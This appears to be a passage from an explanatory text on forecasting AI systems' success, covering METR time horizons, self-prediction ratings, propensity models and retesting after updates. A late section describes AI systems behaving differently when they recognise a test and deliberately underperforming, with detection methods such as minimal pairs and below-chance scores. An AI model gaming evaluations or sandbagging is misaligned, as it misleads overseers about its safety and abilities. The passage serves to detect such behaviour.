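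A company's records of its own work can be used to check AI performance outside benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's research, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports its figures. Without help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Task length could explain some of that gap if the coding tasks take people longer than the checks.

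Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are far too optimistic. The forecast time horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the error may come from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons to make the forecasts. Some real tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

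The choice of an 80% success threshold also matters. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI. If the 46% success rate describes the same agents, their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, and their 50% horizon is roughly two hours. A system can therefore complete many long tasks while being unreliable on short ones. Someone who needs reliability should forecast from the 80% horizon, though the 50% horizon may be more useful to someone who can check results and discard bad ones.

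### Varied tasks or controlled variation

A four-hour software task differs from a four-minute one in many ways besides length. It may involve more files, more planning, and bugs that appear only after others are fixed. METR's scale combines all of these, which helps forecast performance on similar work because the same features tend to occur together there. But the scale doesn't show which feature caused a failure, and the forecast can be wrong for a task that has only some of them, such as one that is long and tedious but otherwise simple.

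Controlled variation is better at isolating a factor's effect than at forecasting performance on different tasks. Sinha and colleagues' running sums isolated the effect of longer execution, but GPT-5's limit of 2,176 steps doesn't directly predict how it would perform on a software project. METR would not count such a sum as one long task because it can be split into parts, just as it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

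The two approaches work best together. A tester can use a varied set of tasks to make the forecast, then change one feature at a time in a few of those tasks to find out what the forecast depends on. For example, giving a system the plan for a four-hour task would show whether planning or carrying out the work limits its success.

The reanalysis also suggests that METR's chart may measure general ability on software tasks rather than time. The flexible model in the reanalysis estimates this ability for each system separately from its time horizon. After rescaling, the ability estimates are almost the same as METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the flexible model's own horizons are. The chart may therefore be a good record of progress in software ability even where the number of hours is wrong.

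### Difficulty for people and for models

Human completion time is a useful measure of task demand only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that what is difficult for people and what is difficult for AI match only partly. They tested several generations of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The models failed more often on items that people expected to be hard, but they also made mistakes on the easiest items. Larger and more heavily trained models improved mostly on the hard items. Someone who saw such a model solve a hard problem could not safely assume it would solve an easy one.

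Those models are long out of date, and their error rates can't be used to estimate those of current models. The more general finding has held up in part. Across METR's software tasks as a whole, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well, despite the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. But it predicted difficulty poorly when METR tested tasks that involve understanding video, and other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

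Before using human difficulty to predict model performance in a new field, a tester can give several models a sample of tasks from that field and compare their results with the times humans take. If the two are only weakly related, a different task demand may still predict performance, because difficulty for models can be quite regular even when human time doesn't capture it.

### Asking the model

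A model can also forecast its own success, which requires no demand ratings and no theory of the task. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* contrasts this with an outside forecaster, which can work before the system attempts anything and can use the same method for many systems.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested self-prediction in 12 models on 38 kinds of task. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, its ability, the effort required, and four other qualities from 1 to 10. The confidence ratings were too optimistic. The effort and ability ratings often predicted failure better than confidence did, and effort was most useful on tasks that needed reasoning.

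On the harder tasks, the best single rating for each model raised AUROC over confidence alone by an average of 0.067 for proprietary models and 0.089 for open ones. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. A program trained to combine all the ratings raised AUROC by 0.107 and 0.169, while simply averaging the ratings lowered it by about 0.1. The best self-prediction therefore required results from past tasks, as an outside forecaster would.

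These ratings came after the attempt, so they help a user decide whether to accept an answer, not whether to assign the task. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that asking models to consider effort and ability beforehand more reliably indicated which tasks to withhold. A fair comparison with demand ratings would use only ratings made before the attempt and hold out the same unfamiliar benchmarks for both methods. The two methods could also complement each other, since a model's ratings may reflect difficulties that no rubric describes.

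### Propensities

A system that is able to do a task may still fail because of a propensity, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way. More capability should never reduce the chance of success, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the chance of $500, so both miss the best option, the 50% chance of $30.

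*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* describes each item by an ideal band, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. For a system whose propensity is θ,

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

where σ is the logistic function. The constant A makes success certain at the middle of the band, and the slope a is steeper for narrow bands, so that success is close to 50% at either limit. If u is infinitely high, the formula becomes the usual curve for a capability.

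In the example, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With the basic slope set at 1, a system with a risk aversion of −1 always succeeds. The chance of success is 54% at 1, 17% at 2 and 4% at 3. An ordinary capability curve could not describe both the cautious and the reckless failures.

The researchers measured four propensities in 12 models, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They used system prompts to push each model in steps towards either extreme. In most cases the measured propensity followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. Exceptions included GPT-4o's introversion, where the correlation was 0.6. A measured propensity therefore usually describes a model together with its prompt, and it can be badly wrong for the same model with a different prompt.

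To test whether propensities improve forecasts, the researchers added ratings of three propensities to ADeLe's 18 capability ratings for items from six existing benchmarks. When random items were held out, AUROC rose by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. When whole benchmarks were held out, it rose by 0.019 (p = 0.0068), and forecasts improved for 10 of the 12 models.

The gain is small, but it came where forecasts are weakest. The result shows that the propensity an item calls for helps predict success. It doesn't directly test the models' measured propensities, because the forecaster received only the item ratings. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings.

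### Recognised tests and deliberate underperformance

Forecasts also assume that the system will behave in use as it did in the test. In psychology experiments, participants who guess what the experimenter expects may act accordingly. An AI system that recognises a test could likewise behave differently from usual.

Checking a forecast against held-out items does not reveal this problem if those items look like the rest of the test. Suppose a system follows a safety rule 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 80% of the time otherwise. If it recognises every item, the forecast will be 99% and the held-out results will match it. In ordinary use, however, the system will break the rule 20 times as often as forecast.

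A tester can use minimal pairs to check whether a system behaves differently when a request looks like a test. One version is a request from ordinary use, with private details replaced by realistic ones. The other makes the same request but adds signs of a test, such as a scoring rule. If behaviour differs, results from the obvious test don't carry over to ordinary use. If it doesn't, the signs may make no difference, or the system may have recognised both versions as tests.

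Deliberate underperformance is harder to handle. Schulz and Scheuber draw on clinical neuropsychology, where a low memory score may reflect poor memory, poor concentration, refusal to take part or an intention to fail. Clinicians first use indicators that do not depend on the score to decide whether it reflects the patient's memory at all, a question they call performance validity.

One indicator is the score on a test with two options per question. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing, and would get 35 or fewer out of 100 less than 0.2% of the time. A score that low suggests that the person knew many of the answers and avoided them.

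An AI system's score below chance rules out simple guessing but doesn't prove that the system meant to fail. A model that always repeats the bag's label would score below chance on stories about transparent bags, and so would a good model marked with a faulty answer key. After checking for these explanations, the tester can ask the same questions again but change the stated consequences of a high score. If accuracy changes, at least one of the scores does not reflect the system's ability.

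A system that deliberately fails some items at random can still score at or above chance, though it may produce an odd pattern, such as failing easy items as often as hard ones. But a system that deliberately fails every item above a chosen level of demand would produce the same results as one that had reached its limit. To tell them apart, the tester needs other evidence, such as ordinary work in which the system regularly handles a higher demand.

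Reliable success on well-controlled items shows that a system can do at least that much, but failure sets an upper limit on its ability only if the system was trying. A forecast that a system will be unable to do something dangerous depends entirely on that upper limit.

### Changes after the test

A forecast applies to the system as tested, including its prompt and tools. Adding a tool can turn a failure into a success, as code did for GPT-4 on the shuffled alphabets. Unless someone has tested the system with and without the tool, the tool's effect hasn't been measured. METR chooses an agent's tools and settings using a small set of development tasks, then measures the horizon on a separate, larger set so that the choice of set-up doesn't inflate the result.

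Schulz and Scheuber distinguish changes in a model's context, meaning the text it receives, from changes to its weights, the numbers set by training. Either can invalidate a forecast. If only the context has changed, starting a new conversation with the old prompt restores the tested system. The effects of retraining persist across conversations, so undoing them requires the old weights.

Unlike a person, an AI system can be copied exactly, so a tester can look for changes by running the old and new versions on the same items. In the earlier memory example, a test of 100 well-chosen items gave an estimate of the level with a standard error of 0.14 objects. If each version takes a separate set of that size, the difference has a standard error of about 0.2, so the tester could detect a change of roughly 0.4 objects. Using the same items for both should make somewhat smaller changes detectable.

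The retest should include items for every demand the forecast relies on, since an update may improve one capability and weaken another. It should also include some items at the highest demand levels in use, because if the old version passed the easier items comfortably, an update could weaken a capability considerably without changing the average score on those items.
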